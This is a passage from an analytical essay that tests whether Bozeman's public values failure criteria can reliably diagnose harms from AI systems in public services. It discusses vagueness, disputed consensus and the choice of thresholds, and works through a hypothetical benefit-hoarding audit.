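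Moore's term "public value" had become loose by then. Alford and O'Flynn (2009), in *Making Sense of Public Value*, found people using it for a new paradigm of government, a rhetorical strategy, a story about managers' work and a way to measure performance. The BBC declared that public value should be the goal of everything it did, and called it a "hard-edged tool for decision-making". Consultants who reviewed the BBC's document thought its use of the term was mainly opportunistic. A writer in the New Statesman asked who could possibly be against public value.

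Alford and O'Flynn reply that Moore never offered public value as an absolute standard. They argue that what is valuable depends on the problems a manager faces, and that a manager can judge one goal more valuable than another without defining value in general. They also treat Bozeman's public values as a separate approach, so Rhodes and Wanna's remark does not apply to it directly.

However, the literature on public values also often leaves its central term undefined. Rutgers (2015), in *As Good as It Gets?*, cites a review of 397 publications on the subject. Only 87 defined the term, and 27 of those gave their own definition. Bozeman is among the few who define it at any length.

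Nabatchi warns against using "public value" and "public values" interchangeably. Rutgers thinks that separating them by one letter only adds to the confusion, and prefers distinct names such as "public value management" for Moore's approach. Rutgers is probably right, but an analyst can avoid most of the confusion by defining the term and naming the specific value at stake.

The word "public" is harder to define. Beck Jørgensen and Rutgers ask whether a majority, a consensus or a philosophical idea determines what the public is. It is also unclear which society's consensus should count for a platform with users in a hundred countries. A diagnosis of Facebook's feed might differ between Poland and the United States.

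Bozeman and Johnson answer Rhodes and Wanna by arguing that the concept's plasticity lets scholars approach the subject in many ways. This is a reasonable defence of a research field, but an auditor needs a term that excludes some cases. According to a model that Alford and O'Flynn borrow from organisational research, broad "umbrella" concepts survive criticism better when practitioners like them. That popularity is not much reassurance, since practitioners may like a concept precisely because it commits them to very little.

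### When every bad outcome counts

Rutgers calls public values a "pantheon concept", after the Roman temple to all the gods, because people have used the term for everything from justice to children's playgrounds. Rutgers attempts an encompassing definition and admits that it may be slightly absurd. The definition covers beliefs about what is desirable or undesirable for a society, whether the effects are direct or indirect, present or future, and whether one person or everybody holds them.

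The definition is so broad that almost any harm seems to count. Suppose a railway launches a chatbot without much testing to save money this year, and the chatbot gives a passenger the wrong departure time, making her miss a job interview. Her economic opportunities have suffered, and an eager analyst could diagnose a public values failure with a short time horizon.

The answer is to apply all the conditions. The railway also publishes an accurate timetable and has staff at the station, so the passenger could have got the information elsewhere. The mistake is therefore annoying but not a public values failure. Applying the conditions strictly has also led to negative or doubtful verdicts in real cases, such as RealPage and Smart Check.

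But some of these exclusions depend on conditions that Bozeman's list does not contain. The harm had to be knowable at the time of the decision, and society had to already recognise the missing protection. The reply therefore works for a tightened version of the criteria, but someone who applied the list as written could still find a failure almost anywhere.

### Whose consensus?

More precise wording does not help when people disagree about the value itself. Some citizens believe that anyone who claims benefits should let the state see their bank records, while others find this degrading. A clearer definition of privacy would only make their disagreement easier to see.

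This is awkward for Bozeman, who defines public values by consensus. Rutgers points out that Bozeman had already conceded in the 2002 article that a lack of consensus "tempers our ability to develop simple analytical tools". Rutgers would leave consensus out of the definition and call a value public if people defend it as being in the general interest. Owning a television would not be a public value just because everybody wants one, but it could become one if people argued that children without a television are missing part of their education.

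Dropping the consensus requirement would make room for minority views and for new technologies that few people have thought about, but it would also make it easier for analysts to present their own opinions as society's. It seems safer to keep the requirement and be less confident in a diagnosis when evidence of consensus is weak.

Rutgers also observes that people usually find it easier to agree on what they don't want. Two voters who disagree about how generous housing support should be may both object when an agency stops someone's support by mistake. This favours a method built around failures. But people who agree that something is bad may still disagree about what to give up to prevent it. Schiff and colleagues' experiment did not include that choice.

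Beck Jørgensen and Rutgers cite a study of good-governance codes in 13 countries. It suggests that values such as impartiality, transparency and accountability may be widespread, at least on paper.

Fukumoto and Bozeman add a "motivation problem" and an "instrument problem" to the identification problem. Motives can complicate the diagnosis of an AI system because a company may serve a public value for profit and an official may profess one without acting on it. Rutgers makes a related point by comparing public values with power, another popular concept whose influence on behaviour is hard to establish. But an analyst can often diagnose a failure without knowing the motives behind it, since the 4,000 households in the benefits example are short of money whatever the agency intended.

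Instrumental values such as transparency cause trouble when people mistake them for ends. An agency that publishes its source code but does not correct the errors has been transparent without helping claimants.

Dahl and Soss (2014), in *Neoliberalism for the common good?*, make the more political objection that leading works on public value avoid basic questions of power and conflict and recommend practices at odds with important democratic values. They also argue that the concept could extend the market-oriented thinking its supporters want to replace. Feldman (2014), in *Public Value Governance or Real Democracy*, believes that Dahl and Soss understate the danger. He writes that public value theorists have borrowed a "market template" in which public managers are supposed to think like entrepreneurs. He also objects that some theorists invite citizens to deliberate but expect managers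 to keep the discussion under control.

Like Rhodes and Wanna, Dahl and Soss mainly criticise work on how to govern and manage. An analyst who applies Bozeman's criterion of values articulation must at least examine whether citizens could influence a decision. But the objection still applies to any appeal to consensus. A survey might find that 85% of citizens accept automated checks on benefit claimants, even though most of them will never claim benefits themselves. An agency's own analyst who announces what society agrees on also acts rather like a Platonic guardian.

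A diagnosis should therefore report who rejects the value and whether those people had any power over the decision. Readers can then see whose agreement the verdict depends on, although the disagreement will remain.

### Why a formula cannot find the threshold

Suppose an agency wrongly stops payments to one household in 100,000. Hardly anyone would call this a public values failure, but most people would if it wrongly stopped payments to half of all households. Between these extremes, no single additional household seems to make the difference. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, yet if you keep removing grains, eventually there is no heap.

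Most useful words are vague, and the vagueness does little harm in clear cases such as Robodebt. It matters more if many real deployments are borderline. Nobody knows how many are, but Cohen's kappa for a mixed set of cases would give some idea of how often assessors disagree.

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that computer scientists cannot solve the problem of vagueness just by defining safety or fairness mathematically. It describes three philosophical accounts of vagueness and connects each one to a common approach to values in AI.

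| Account | Where a heap begins | Approach in AI | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | At an exact number of grains, even if nobody knows it | Learn people's preferences from their behaviour | Behaviour can be hard to observe, and observing it may require surveillance |
| Ontic incomparabilism | Nowhere, because even complete knowledge would not reveal a boundary | Let people refuse a system that ignores their values | Refusal alone may not lead to a fairer system |
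| Semantic indeterminism | Wherever a community agrees to draw the line | Measure whether outcomes are equitable | Different communities use different definitions |

Dobbe and colleagues also draw on systems engineering, which treats safety as a property that emerges from how people and technical components interact. For example, the fraud model's safety depends partly on what caseworkers do with its flags, so it cannot be judged from a description of the model alone.

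Some decisions are also what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices. The options differ so much in kind that none is better than the others, but they aren't equal either. The benefits agency might have to choose between a model that finds 300 more frauds and one that wrongly suspends 200 fewer families. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to set up ways for the people affected to respond, including by dissenting from the whole design, rather than make such choices for everybody else.

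Their argument is convincing, but it does not rule out thresholds. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is useful even though driving does not suddenly become dangerous at 31. Legislators chose the number, and drivers and police can apply it. A society could likewise choose a threshold for public values failure without claiming to have discovered it in the data.

Dobbe and colleagues use "vagueness" broadly enough to include conflicts between groups with different values. Deliberation is a sensible response to these conflicts too, but it may not resolve them. For example, a city could hold ten meetings about its fraud model and the same two groups could still disagree.

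### Unclear values in practice

Unclear values can also harm the people who have to act on them. Moats, Ruckenstein and colleagues raise this concern in *The dark side of public values in algorithmic systems* (2026), drawing on ethnographic studies in five European countries. They argue that organisations can achieve the opposite of what they intended. Problems arise when values become disconnected from local conditions, from the people who must put them into practice or from other values.

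Moats and colleagues name five such problems. The examples below are real or invented cases that illustrate each name in its ordinary sense, and none come from their fieldwork.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Value narrowing | Amsterdam's bias tests reduced fairness to the rate of wrongful flags, which left out what happened to people after an investigation |
| Value tickboxing | A court attaches the required warning to a secret risk score, and the judge uses the score exactly as before |
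| Value pushing | Managers choose an AI system to make a hospital more efficient and leave the radiologists to make it safe |
| Value mismatch | A tool for reviewing veterans' contracts looked for savings, but hospital staff needed working patient lifts |
| Value projection | A city assumes that benefit recipients want quicker decisions, when they mostly want someone to listen to them |

Tickboxing and narrowing show why it is hard to decide how precisely to define a value. If "fairness" is left undefined, an agency can claim to have achieved it without changing anything. Defining it as one error rate gives the agency something to measure, but may leave out most of what people meant by the word.

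Ethnography is good at showing how such problems develop in a particular workplace, but less good at showing how common they are. In *Finding the value of values* (2026), a commentary on the article, Scharlach recommends using other methods as well and argues that many categories of values are slippery, not only public ones.

### Three defences of the criteria

One defence is that the criteria were meant to prompt deliberation, not to measure failure. Rutgers describes Bozeman's framework as a heuristic, an aid for noticing consequences that people might otherwise overlook. It can serve this purpose without a threshold. For example, an official who asks who profits when a claim is refused may discover something important whether or not the answer counts as benefit hoarding.

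But if the criteria are only prompts, as this defence holds, identifying a "public values failure" only starts a discussion and doesn't establish that anything has failed. An agency could discuss every criterion and then carry on as before. Bozeman did want to improve deliberation, but he also presented the criteria as a way to diagnose failures.

Another defence comes from law, where vague terms become more useful as cases accumulate. People have to take "reasonable care" to avoid injuring others, and no statute could list everything this requires. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a ball hit a woman standing in the road outside a cricket ground. Balls had left the ground only a handful of times in about thirty years, and the House of Lords decided that the club had not been negligent. In *Miller v Jackson* (1977), balls left another ground several times a season, and the Court of Appeal found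 the club negligent. Neither court set a permitted number of balls a year, but a club whose players hit one into the road every week can tell from these cases that a judge would probably find it negligent.

The criteria could develop in a similar way, but more case studies from scholars wouldn't be enough. A court hears both sides and gives reasons, and later courts must generally follow a higher court's decision or explain why the new case is different, whereas nobody has to follow a scholar's diagnosis of benefit hoarding. An ombudsman or a national audit office could act more like a court by publishing short decisions on AI systems, including decisions that found no failure. After fifty decisions, agencies would have a much better idea of what to avoid.

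Courts also tolerate less vagueness when the consequences are severe. In the United States, they can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits. The comparison with law therefore better supports using the criteria to start an investigation than to punish an agency.

The last defence is that lists of principles are no more precise. "Fairness" is at least as vague as "benefit hoarding", and Scharlach's argument suggests that other kinds of values would have similar trouble. Even legislators often leave the details to others. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for regulating AI, quoted by Dobbe and colleagues, gave developers some discretion over the precise technical means of complying.

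All this is true, but it shows only that the two methods share a weakness. If they are equally vague, an official might sensibly choose the principle list because colleagues already know it. The case for Bozeman's criteria therefore needs a different argument, such as that they would identify problems the list would miss.

### A threshold for benefit hoarding

Bozeman includes no number in the criterion of benefit hoarding, but someone could add one. Suppose the law in one region entitles 20,000 children a year to a free hearing test within eight weeks. A company runs the booking system and uses an AI model to allocate the free appointments. It also sells private tests, so it makes money when parents give up waiting. The region could adopt this rule for finding benefit hoarding:

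1. The law entitles people to the good.
2. Whoever controls access gains when an entitled person goes without.
3. At least 5% of entitled applicants do not get the good in time, and this share is clearly higher than where the gatekeeper has nothing to gain.
4. The problem continues for 90 days after a public body with the power to stop it has been told.

The final condition reflects Bozeman's requirement that the public sector also fall short. The figures of 5% and 90 days are invented, but an auditor could apply the rule. The rule would also show what evidence is missing in a real case such as WISeR, where nobody has published an independent check of the refusals.

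Suppose the auditor takes a random sample of 400 entitled applicants and finds that 32 of them, or 8%, did not get a test in time. In a neighbouring region where public employees make the bookings, the figure is 3%. Allowing for sampling error, the company's true rate is probably between 5.3% and 10.7%, which is above the threshold. If the auditor had found 28 children instead of 32, the range would be 4.5% to 9.5%, and the evidence would not be enough to show that the rate exceeds the threshold, even though about 1,400 children across the region would still have gone without a timely test.

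Two thresholds would work better than one. The auditor could close the case if the whole range was below 2%, and find hoarding if the whole range was above 5% and the other conditions held. Cases with any other range, including the one with 28 children, would go to a panel that included parents and clinicians. Auditors should then agree more often on the clear cases, and people could spend their time deliberating about the doubtful ones.

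Even this version would lose some of the criterion's usefulness. Suppose 600 of the children have parents who don't speak the national language, and the booking system fails all of them and nobody else. The overall failure rate is only 3%, too low for a finding of hoarding. The auditor could examine these children separately, but would have to suspect the problem first, and a random sample of 400 would include only about 12 of them.

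Requiring a legal entitlement would also exclude many early warnings. The criterion is meant to identify problems that markets and governments overlook, but it would apply only where legislators had already noticed them. Bozeman's own example of seeds that farmers cannot save would probably be excluded, since farmers had no general legal entitlement to seed they could replant.

The company could also adjust to the rule by keeping the failure rate at 4%, or by making the application form so tedious that some parents never apply and are left out of the figures. Counting all entitled children would prevent the second trick, but the company would then also be blamed when parents didn't want a test.

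A single percentage also doesn't reflect how much people need the good. A 5% failure rate may be tolerable for a routine hearing test and disastrous for insulin. The region could set a different threshold for each service, but it would then have to decide how much each one matters, which is the kind of judgement the number was supposed to replace.

It also matters who chooses the numbers, as with the cut-off for a defendant's risk score. The region's elected council, rather than the company, could set the figure in public before the audit, when nobody knows which verdict it will produce.
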